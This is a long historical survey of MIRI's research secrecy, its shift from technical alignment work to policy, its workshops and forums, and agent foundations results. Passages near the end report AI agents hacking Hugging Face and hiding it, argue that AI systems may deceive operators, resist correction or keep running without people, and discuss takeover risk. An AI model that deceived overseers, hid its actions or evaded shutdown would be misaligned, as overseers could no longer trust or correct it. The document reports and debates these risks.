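Taylor, who had led the machine learning agenda, left MIRI in 2017, before it announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she described the secrecy while the new projects were starting. She wrote that she learned almost nothing about her colleagues' secret projects, and that MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, since someone with a secret project might have to admit to having one. They were supposed to go to an executive, who could put them in touch with people doing similar work.

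People also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, saying that open discussion would make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. But she had enjoyed her early work at MIRI, which included some of her best research, and she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia.

Soares replied that Taylor was honestly reporting her memories but had misunderstood several of their conversations. He recalled that researchers had wanted private projects, then kept discussing exactly what was private. He had told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they could get back to work. Taylor remembered hearing the rule from her superiors at a meeting and objecting to it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. Even by Soares's account, questions about privacy were distracting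 people from their research, although secrecy was partly meant to help them concentrate.

Other people argued about whether the rule made sense. One thought that MIRI should want its researchers to talk to each other as freely as possible if they understood the dangers of AI better than other people. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies share secrets only with those who need them, because even trustworthy people make mistakes. A third suggested that an organisation should have rules before it discovers anything dangerous, since it might be too late afterwards. Taylor replied that this rule protected very little, because a researcher could say "I'm working on something secret" without revealing what it was. This is a strong objection to the rule she described, but not to keeping research secret from the public.

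Taylor made a broader criticism in *Occupational Infohazards* (December 2021). She argued that nobody could judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the evidence for it was also secret. For example, she had taken a remark by Soares to imply that MIRI already knew of a workable design for AGI. He told her in 2021 that he had not thought this likely, and she added a correction.

Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017 and thought MIRI's secrecy was one of many influences that contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, mainly blamed a group of MIRI's critics whom Taylor knew. She disputed this, and outsiders have no good way to settle the question.

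### "Largely failed"

MIRI's reports on the new projects became less hopeful each year. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" but slower than it would have liked, partly because software takes a long time to develop. In December 2019 it still saw steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope for it to make it their main work.

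Soares was unsure which of three causes was responsible:

- MIRI might have carried out the project badly.
- The problem might simply be very hard.
- The theory behind the project might be wrong.

He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the projects, some moved on to other experiments, and some left. MIRI had grown considerably by then. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about twice its 2018 spending, though that money also paid for other research and for moving staff during the pandemic.

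If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, other researchers could try it again, but if the theory was wrong, they would be wasting their time. Nobody outside MIRI could tell which was true without knowing what it had tried. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that other people could neither check MIRI's conclusions nor learn from them. MIRI had written about its general mistakes, but the critic knew of no detailed account of why particular approaches had failed. Soares had not included this among the drawbacks he listed in 2018, and it may have been the most serious, because a failed project can still be useful to a field if people know how it failed.

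### How the policy lapsed

By 2022 MIRI was trying to share more of its thinking. After several failed attempts to produce a version it was happy with, it released a largely unedited draft that Yudkowsky had written in 2017. Bensinger explained that MIRI had become less sure of the best way forward and had come to think that more candid discussion across the field would help. Sharing ideas also took less time away from other valuable work, because Soares and Yudkowsky were no longer concentrating on alignment research. Bensinger now wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that the field could move to whichever worked best.

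These comments reversed part of the 2018 argument, but Bensinger did not say that the policy was over. Some research at MIRI remained confidential. From September 2022, Thomas Kwa was on a small team there, advised by Soares, that hoped to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. He described the experience in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue with two interviewers.

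Kwa's team could share its own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to share his. The project was meant to teach the team how Soares thought, so the team often had trouble telling whose idea something was. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they might help people build more capable AI. The concern was that a useful way of thinking could spread from MIRI to other alignment researchers and then to companies such as OpenAI.

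Kwa came to think that the team had too little evidence for this concern and had been too cautious. When the team discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would mean less outside feedback, and here it seems to have wasted months of a researcher's work. Inexperience and trouble communicating with Soares were also reasons the team achieved little.

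Soares replied that the confidentiality agreement was really with the team's leader, Vivek Hebbar, and that the other members were supposed to rely on Hebbar's judgement, not Soares's. He had tried to explain this to the team, perhaps unsuccessfully. He also denied being confident that he had dangerous ideas. He thought that some of his ideas might speed up AI if he worked on them, but that most ideas don't work.

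By its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI's top priority was communication and policy, though it still supported some technical research. During its 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for a list of its outputs and what each had cost, and suggested that MIRI had not provided one because of secrecy. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago", but that it didn't publish complete lists because it wanted to be free to try unusual projects without justifying each in detail.

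Speaking for himself, Sabien called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing. MIRI is not known to have announced the end of its nondisclosure policy, so there is no definite date for when it stopped applying.

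## MIRI's move from technical research to communication and policy

Soares reported in December 2020 that MIRI's main project had largely failed, and he had no new plan to announce. For the next two years, MIRI looked for one while supporting agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 projects on a smaller scale. MIRI (2024) reported spending $5.4 million in 2022, less than in any other year from 2019 to 2023.

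### The dialogues and "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky and Soares spent much of 2021 and 2022 explaining why they had become pessimistic. MIRI published long conversations between them and researchers who disagreed, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could still hope he was wrong about something important and prepare to take advantage of it. MIRI's leaders thought that most researchers were working on irrelevant questions or assuming away the main difficulties, and that MIRI itself had made little progress compared with what was needed.

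In June 2022 Yudkowsky collected his reasons for pessimism in the essay "AGI Ruin". One main reason was that people must align a dangerously capable system on the first try, because a failure could kill everyone. They can train and test a system safely only while it is weak, and its good behaviour then has to last once it is strong. He thought the problem could be solved in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the book would contain simple methods that work. Agent foundations researchers had been looking for some of what would be in that book, but he no longer expected anyone to find enough of it in time.

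Christiano replied that people can still learn a lot from failures before the first critical try, because weaker systems may deceive their operators or resist correction in ways that researchers can study safely. Yudkowsky expected the most important problems to appear only in systems too capable to experiment on. They disagreed mainly about how much weak systems resemble strong ones.

### Going public in 2023

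For a long time, many people at MIRI had thought it unwise to talk much about how powerful AI could become, because doing so might excite others into building it faster. They changed their minds after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview in February 2023, and in March he published an article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

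MIRI (2023) also announced a change of leadership that October. Malo Bourgon, who had long run the institute day to day, became chief executive, Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths until public interest in AI opened up some new ones. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget.

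Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, thought MIRI's staff were used to people in the technology industry dismissing their arguments and had wrongly expected the public to do the same. She also admitted and regretted a mistake in the wording of the TIME article, which she had helped to edit. It said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nobody at MIRI had foreseen how readers would react. MIRI's leaders kept the idea itself. In October 2026 Soares said on a podcast that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

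Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI in December 2023. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario, a question MIRI would not have predicted at the start of the year. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still told the senators that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In early January 2024, he announced a MIRI strategy with different priorities.

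### The January 2024 strategy

Bourgon's strategy covered policy, communication and research, and he expected the first two to come before research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

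The argument for the change has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Smarter-than-human AI may be near.** MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most said less than ten years, but one said 52, which raised the mean. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been more impressive than some of them expected.
2. **Technical research is too slow.** MIRI's leaders knew at first hand how their own projects had gone. Their low opinion of everyone else's work was more open to dispute, and researchers such as Christiano did dispute it.
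3. **Officials and the public are now willing to listen.** The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This was a big change, but none of them had agreed to stop.
4. **A halt is therefore the better bet.** Bourgon thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, and that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

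MIRI concluded only that campaigning for a worldwide halt has a better chance than technical research, so pointing out that a halt is improbable is a weak objection. Critics need to show that research has a better chance or that campaigning does harm. One reader of the strategy argued that it would do harm, because MIRI would probably fail to gain political influence but would discourage people who might have helped solve the technical problem.

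MIRI also printed a staff member's dissent in a footnote. The dissenter accepted a short campaign for regulation but thought that in the long run MIRI was better suited to research. It could use its experience with agent foundations to develop theories that regulators need, such as how to measure whether a system is safe. The dissenter thought strong technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies were in shorter supply than philosophical arguments for the public. The dissenter also thought that influencing the companies was more likely to work within one to three years than winning substantial regulation.

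MIRI moved further from this advice during the year. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough.

### The Agent Foundations team leaves

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the Agent Foundations team and sponsored it within MIRI. By 2024 they expected AI to advance too quickly for the team's work to produce significant results in time, and they had turned to other priorities. MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

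MIRI's senior leaders had considered at least two alternatives. The team could have stayed and changed its research focus, or become an independent group under MIRI's "fiscal sponsorship", an arrangement in which a charity receives and administers donations for a particular project. MIRI had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The leaders decided parting ways "made the most sense", but did not say what was wrong with the alternatives. They praised the team's "stellar work" and its attempt to solve one of the most important problems people face.

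Demski gave his own account about a month after he lost his job. Discussions about the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant applications and a job search. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him to keep doing roughly the same research, and he planned to.

Demski also said that secret work at MIRI had left him "somewhat burned-out". He said there had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, whereas Soares had expected secrecy to speed it up.

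### What is a pause for?

The decision puzzled some people who agreed with MIRI about the danger. A pause in AI development is valuable largely because people can use the extra time. One reader of the announcement asked why MIRI would not at least administer funds for research on the problems it wanted people to solve in that time.

One reason is that Soares and Yudkowsky did not think people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They wanted people to become more intelligent first, for instance by "uploading" (copying a human brain into a computer), and then work on alignment. The reader had anticipated this and replied that one would still want to give these more capable people as much earlier work as possible. Others doubted that uploading was realistic, since it might be many decades away.

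Another critic put the objection as a product:

$$\text{progress} = \text{years of delay} \times \text{useful alignment insights per year}$$

By this measure, a long pause without research achieves nothing, and doubling the rate of research is worth as much as doubling the length of the pause. The formula leaves out other benefits of delay, such as the extra years everyone would live if AI would otherwise kill them, but it shows why someone who wants a pause might also want to fund theoretical research.

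Rob Bensinger, responding for MIRI, said that it still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, including work that would be useful only if a pause happened. He said MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, although he thought it was good that the research existed. This reasonably explains why MIRI stopped funding the team, but not why it rejected fiscal sponsorship, which would have allowed other donors to fund the work.

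Some also thought the split could help the researchers. One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the decision but, after talking to the team, did not publish it. He concluded that the researchers would be better off choosing their own direction and raising their own money than staying at an institute that "was not hopeful about their work". Another reader pointed out that the research might now attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics, and that MIRI could campaign more boldly without affecting the researchers' reputation.

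### Technical governance

MIRI still employs technical researchers, but most of them now work on how governments could stop AI development. Its Technical Governance Team, which started in 2024, studies, for example, whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that companies use to train AI, and how to build tamper-resistant chips that report their own use.

The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four possible futures. The team prefers the one in which countries build an off switch and agree to a halt. It thinks the other three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe: governments regulate AI as lightly as they do now, a single country gains control over AI development everywhere, or countries slow each other down with sabotage and threats.

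In November 2025 the team published a draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It proposes to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using present AI systems that are safe. The draft gives officials a specific proposal to criticise, much as the 2014 agenda gave mathematicians specific problems. The team cannot determine through research whether any government will adopt it, because that is a political question.

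### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They conclude that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone. The book became a bestseller, and several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking.

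Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. She objected that they had reached the same conclusions in 2008, when Yudkowsky was imagining very different, hand-coded systems. Modern AI learns from human writing, which is full of human values, and she thought this might count against their argument.

Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that the argument had never depended on one kind of system. Yudkowsky had originally claimed that alignment would be hard even if builders understood every part of their machine, and they understand much less about trained networks. Another critic answered that this supports only the claim that a superintelligence would be hard to make safe. To conclude that everyone would die, the critic argued, one must also rule out a system that makes a deal with people, or one that has no goals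 of its own and works like a tool. The critic thought this would take detailed knowledge of how real systems work. Sabien replied that MIRI's predictions about deception and unintended goals were already coming true in current systems.

### MIRI in 2026

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year, and its median projection for 2026 was $8 million. The money was mainly for communication and governance, though a small amount of alignment research continued inside MIRI. The communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

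By mid-2026 MIRI was running a daily news service, AI StopWatch. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that the service also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those will become more interested in the long-term risks. The governance team had six papers accepted at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. MIRI had also received donations that it said would allow bolder plans.

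In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign called "Do Not Accept", with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. LessWrong user rcc (*rcc's Shortform*, 2026) welcomed the effort but thought the campaign's video would persuade few newcomers, because it appeals to fear of extinction without defining superintelligence or explaining why it would cause extinction. Another user disagreed, arguing that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI could kill everyone.

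MIRI has also returned to some very old arguments. In 2018, Soares treated the suggestion that someone could just unplug a dangerous AI as a confusion of the past, but MIRI's work to clear it up had evidently not reached all policymakers. In late 2026, MIRI published a memo answering that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running without people.

In July of that year, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. Gioino reports that Soares said the incident gave him hope, because people could see parts of his argument happen without any known lasting harm. This is close to Christiano's point that people can learn from early failures, though it is easier to learn from them that a danger exists than how to remove it. Soares remained very pessimistic. He thought it more likely than not that humanity had less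 than a decade left, but did not consider this inevitable.

### Staff verdicts on the old research

MIRI's official judgement is that it played a central role in building the alignment field, but that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It had already said in late 2024 that research, both its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In both statements MIRI was judging whether the work would be finished in time, not saying that the theorems were uninteresting or that the researchers chose the wrong problems.

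Individual staff have judged agent foundations more favorably. Sabien, speaking for himself, rated the team as highly as the book. In his experience, projects rarely succeeded unless somebody with a clear and ambitious vision took charge, and small, well-defined projects worked out more often than large or vague ones.

A potential donor had asked Sabien how MIRI could tell whether a project had met its goals and whether those goals had been worth pursuing. For agent foundations, he cited the influence the team's ideas had had on how people discuss agency. That is evidence of intellectual success, but he did not claim that anyone had used the ideas to make an AI system safer. He also told the donor that MIRI's next projects would be unlike anything it had done before, so its record would be of limited help in predicting their results.

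## Forums, workshops and fellowships

Very few universities offered positions in agent foundations, so MIRI and its supporters relied mostly on online forums and short residential programs to recruit researchers, train them and check their work.

### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

LessWrong was the main meeting place in the early years. Yudkowsky, Dai and others worked out new decision theories there in posts and comments. Anyone could join in, but the site put off some academics. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), researchers sent there wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

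MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced a separate site in March 2015 for technical discussion of the problems in the 2014 agenda and similar ones. MIRI wanted a place to publish partial results (MIRI, *An Astounding Year*, 2015), and its researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts there in the first year (MIRI, *2015 in review*, 2016). Kosoy posted much of her research on "optimal estimators", a separate approach to logical uncertainty, on the forum before any of it was formally published.

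The new forum's rules caused an argument on the day it opened. They seemed to make AI and machine learning off-topic, and one reader called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower". The organisers changed the wording to discourage only posts about general advances in those fields. A contributor who worked for MIRI added that a post on whether deep learning systems could learn human values would be welcome.

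The critic was not satisfied, arguing that theory and practice usually advance together, so researchers should start with problems such as a recommendation system that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics. The MIRI contributor agreed that a small-scale study of this kind would fit the forum, but thought it was easier to first solve the problem assuming unlimited computing power. The critic also expected AGI within 10 to 15 years, which the contributor thought fairly unlikely, and another participant put the median close to 2070. The critic's forecast now looks much better. That doesn't settle which research was best, but it means the forum's lack of engineers mattered more than its founders expected.

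The AI Alignment Forum replaced this site in October 2018. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) explained how it would let specialists talk to each other without shutting out newcomers. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. The software recommends someone to the moderators as a possible member if existing members often promote and upvote that person's work.

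The team behind LessWrong built the forum, and MIRI helped to move the old posts across. The first series to appear there was *Embedded Agency*. A few weeks later MIRI announced that it would keep most of its own results private, so the field gained a better public forum just as its main institute began to publish less. The forum still grew, partly because it covered all technical alignment research. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*

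### MIRIx groups and summer fellows

Online discussion could introduce people to the problems, but MIRI also wanted to see how they worked. After its first research workshops, it supported several kinds of event:

| Program | First held | Length | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRIx groups | 2014 | A single meeting to several days | 36 events in 2015 |
| MIRI Summer Fellows | 2015 | 16 days to three weeks | 14 people in 2016, 30 places in 2018 |
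| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | 2018 | Four to five days | Eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019 |

The MIRIx groups began in Los Angeles, where Garrabrant, Demski and a few others wanted to hold their own version of MIRI's workshops. They first called theirs "mini MIRI workshops", but MIRI thought the name implied that it was in charge and suggested "MIRIx", by analogy with TEDx. In May, MIRI (2014) offered to pay the expenses of similar groups elsewhere. A meeting could be as simple as some friends reading MIRI's papers, writing on whiteboards and going out to dinner.

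MIRI openly said that it hoped to find people to hire this way. The groups also reached people who did well elsewhere. Tom Everitt, who later developed causal incentive models, was the contact for the group in Canberra. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with four others, was the contact in Oxford. The groups may not have led to this research, since people already interested in a subject are more likely to organise meetings about it. MIRI had ended the program by 2024.

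The summer fellows program, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, was more intensive. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the fellows spent four days at a rationality retreat, took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, and worked together on research problems for three days. The last three days included forecasting practice and individual conversations with MIRI's researchers. The fellows included undergraduates, assistant professors and start-up founders.

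MIRI said the main purpose was to teach, but the first program had also produced one full-time and two part-time researchers. Applications rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. MIRI thought the 2018 program was better than earlier ones at starting lasting collaborations. It ended with participants writing up their ideas as blog posts, so new researchers learned from the start to publish on forums.

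### Recruiting programmers

MIRI's private projects needed engineers as well as mathematicians. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops were meant to find these engineers, although MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality also hoped to send people to other safety organisations. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* says participants came largely from communities such as functional programming, the style used in Haskell. They stayed for free at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California, and discussed forecasts, technical problems and ways of thinking about AI risk.

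MIRI hired one person full-time from the 2018 workshops. Four other participants became interns, and MIRI thought about ten more had a good chance of joining within a year. The workshops usually had about 15 participants, so this was a slow way to hire, but MIRI was looking for very unusual candidates. MIRI (2019) said in its appeal for donations that its hires and job trials typically came from these workshops, and that it had added eight research staff in two years.

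In *AIRCS workshop: How I failed to be recruited at MIRI* (2020), the logician Arthur Milchior described attending the workshop as a candidate for a MIRI internship. MIRI invited him to California before he had taken its test, a two-day programming project that it paid him to do. He wrote that it was extremely awkward to take part in group exercises about his feelings while MIRI was considering him. MIRI turned him down about half a week after the workshop.

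Buck Shlegeris, the recruiter, replied that Milchior had misunderstood several things, including the exercises, but agreed that the workshop had decided the matter. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, and the workshop confirmed this. Milchior said he would have liked to hear that earlier, but he was still glad he went. Another commenter thought the situation had troubled him more than it would most people. His experience shows a difficulty with combining a retreat and a job interview, since candidates who want the job have a reason to hide their doubts. MIRI linked to the review in its newsletter.

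The last of these workshops took place in early 2020, before the pandemic. By the end of that year, Soares and Yudkowsky had also lost hope in the project MIRI most wanted engineers for. As of 2023, MIRI had no plans to hold more workshops.

### How Garrabrant and Soares joined

Logical induction, the best-known result of this period, depended on nearly all of these venues. Garrabrant (2018), in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, lists the steps:

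1. **June 2013:** He published his first LessWrong post, on how to combine different probabilities for the same event.
2. **December 2013:** He described an idea about logical uncertainty to someone at his local LessWrong meetup. It was Demski, who was almost the only other person working on the same problem. Demski said the idea was either wrong or equivalent to his own.
3. **April 2014:** They started the first MIRIx group to work on it, and eventually gave the idea up.
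4. **August 2014:** They discussed the problem with MIRI's researchers in Berkeley. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed a new test for the group to work on.
5. **March 2015:** He found a clumsy algorithm that passed the test, and became a MIRI contractor to write it up.
6. **July 2015:** At the first summer fellows program, he defined a goal, inductive coherence, that he hoped would help him combine this algorithm with Demski's approach.
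7. **December 2015:** He joined MIRI full-time.
8. **February 2016:** On his way to work, he realised that both approaches were special cases of a market that no gambler could beat.

The test in the fourth step came from Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many sets of numbers. The proportion that begin with the digit *d* is about

$$\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

For *d* = 1 this is about 30%. For example, three of the first ten powers of two, from 1 to 512, begin with a 1 (1, 16 and 128). Garrabrant wanted an algorithm that would give this probability to a similar claim about numbers far too large for anyone to calculate. This gave the group a definite way to tell whether an idea had failed, and all their ideas failed for about six months.

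Working in one office also helped. When Garrabrant told his colleagues about the market, Jessica Taylor pointed out that they could use a continuity argument like the one behind reflective oracles. She and Garrabrant proved the central result the same day.

MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credited the organization's fundraiser and summer workshops with making it possible to hire Garrabrant. But Garrabrant has said that he had already been in contact with MIRI for a year, and that he was very lucky to meet Demski. LessWrong made such meetings more likely by bringing together the few people who cared about the problem. Demski accepted a MIRI fellowship in 2016 (MIRI, *September 2016 Newsletter*, 2016), and he and Garrabrant later wrote *Embedded Agency*.

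Soares joined much faster. He was working at Google when he read Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays, about a year before he wrote *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014). In mid-2013 he began donating to MIRI and studying mathematics. MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. They did, and within weeks he was a research associate. Over the following year he wrote or co-wrote twelve papers and became a full-time researcher. He began leading MIRI in 2015.

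MIRI designed its workshops as a cheap way to test people before hiring them, and this clearly worked with Soares. But these two cases are well known because they succeeded. MIRI has not published how many capable people came to its events and then lost interest, so it is hard to say how well the system worked overall.

### Later programs

Other organisations now do much of this training. MATS pairs junior researchers with mentors, some of whom work on agent foundations. PIBBSS, since renamed Principles of Intelligence, brings in people who study intelligent behaviour in fields such as biology and the social sciences. Dovetail, a small research group led by Alex Altair, focuses on agent foundations.

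The field also has its own conferences. Iliad, which organises the ILIAD conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, has held meetings on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh since 2025. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day conference there in March 2026, with about 35 places, very few for an academic conference.

### Forum posts and peer review

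According to the reference page *AI Alignment Forum*, the forum's founders might have started a journal or a conference if they had begun two decades earlier, but they thought an online forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

Ideas could be shared and tested faster on forums and at workshops than in journals. Soares and Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2017, but it did not appear in a journal until 2020. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about proof length at a workshop in 2015, then revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false before the end of the year. Journals also seldom publish ideas that fail, so other researchers may waste time on the same ideas. On a forum, people can post a guess, say how unsure they are and withdraw it a week later.

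Forum review may not be more comprehensive than peer review. Most forum commenters have read the same essays and accept the same basic picture of the problem. When Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's papers to outside academics in 2016, one reviewer found gaps that MIRI's own researchers had missed in a proof. Peer review can miss errors too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* appeared at a respected AI conference, and nine years later Wyeth and his co-authors reported that its main result was not quite correct.

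Forum posts are also hard to find. Academic databases mostly leave them out, and a result may be spread over several posts and a long discussion in the comments. MIRI's researchers recognised this problem and, within days of opening their forum in 2015, wrote digests of the work on three topics. But few academics will look for such digests unless they already know the field exists.

In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023) took for granted that the research was worth doing and discussed whether the field should become more like an ordinary academic one. Matt MacDermott thought few people had yet tried to develop a useful theory of agency, so he wanted many more, with different kinds of expertise, to try. Nora Ammann also wanted a wider range of approaches, because researchers can't know in advance which details of agency a theory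 can safely ignore. She wanted researchers to stay in close contact with people doing applied safety work.

The dialogue also contains an argument for leaving small groups alone. On this view, much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", groups that spend years on a problem and whose partial results look unimpressive from outside. Copying academia would not help much, because at least 90% of academic work in science and technology (a guess) is predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad. The argument includes a concession that many people who claim deep expertise are frauds or mistaken, which is a good reason to want outside reviewers.

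MacDermott suggested a "Reverse MATS", in which junior alignment researchers would work as assistants to senior academics in fields such as information theory. The assistant could warn the academic about mistakes obvious to anyone who has read the forums, such as assuming that a trained system will adopt the goal its trainers rewarded. Ammann was less sure that juniors should be central to the plan, and put more weight on workshops and conferences. She had also seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose sight of AI risk.

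Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel thought that money would not persuade academics to join, and that they would need to believe the problem was interesting and solvable with their own methods. But MacDermott knew of no good introduction that made a common-sense case for the research and looked respectable enough for an academic to cite in support of a project.

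## Agent foundations research outside MIRI, 2019 to 2026

In a review of its public research at the end of 2020, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism as the two most interesting projects. Kosoy is still developing infra-Bayesianism. Garrabrant later developed a theory of time and causation, and was still publishing on it after MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in 2024. By then other researchers were asking different questions, such as whether an AI would think in the same concepts as people.

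### Cartesian frames

*Embedded Agency* left open how to divide the world into an agent and its surroundings. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat each possible division as a "frame". A frame consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the outcome in *W* of each combination:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

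Their example is a driver who can take a scenic seaside road, which is slow in the rain, or a highway. She then discovers a country road that is always fast and has a nice view. The numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without the last row, the table describes the driver before her discovery. It also describes a driver who knows about the country road but has promised not to take it. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild treat the driver who has made the promise as a "subagent" of the driver who hasn't, and they apply the same idea to a sales department inside a company. Swapping the rows and columns makes the weather the agent and the driver its environment.

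This is a precise language for describing what agents can do at different levels of detail. It doesn't specify which parts of the world are worth treating as agents, or what an agent should choose.

### Working out what came first

Judea Pearl's methods for finding causes in data require someone to choose the variables first, and that choice can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts with only a set of possibilities and considers every way of splitting it into independent factors. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be split by whether a number is below 2 and whether it is even, since the two answers together identify the number. There are three ways to split this set into two factors, besides leaving it whole, but a set of 24 possibilities has more than 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> factorisations.

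The "history" of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. His full theorem also covers conditional independence.

For example, suppose Ann answers a question, saying yes 70% of the time. Bob hears her and repeats her answer 80% of the time, whatever it is. Someone who sees only a list of their answers will notice that the answers are correlated, but this doesn't show who spoke first. It helps to look at how often the answers match. They match 80% of the time whether Ann says yes or no, but 90% of the time when Bob says yes and only 63% when he says no. So Ann's answer *A* is independent of the match *M*, while Bob's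 answer *B* is not. Writing *h* for a history:

1. Anyone who knows Bob's answer and whether the answers match can work out Ann's. Every factor behind Ann's answer is therefore behind Bob's answer or behind the match.
2. Ann's answer is independent of the match, so they presumably share no factors.
3. All the factors behind Ann's answer are therefore behind Bob's, and hers came first.

$$h(A) \subseteq h(B) \cup h(M), \quad h(A) \cap h(M) = \varnothing \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; h(A) \subseteq h(B)$$

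The second step assumes that the independence is not a coincidence. If Ann said yes exactly half the time, the match would be independent of Bob's answer too, and the clue would disappear.

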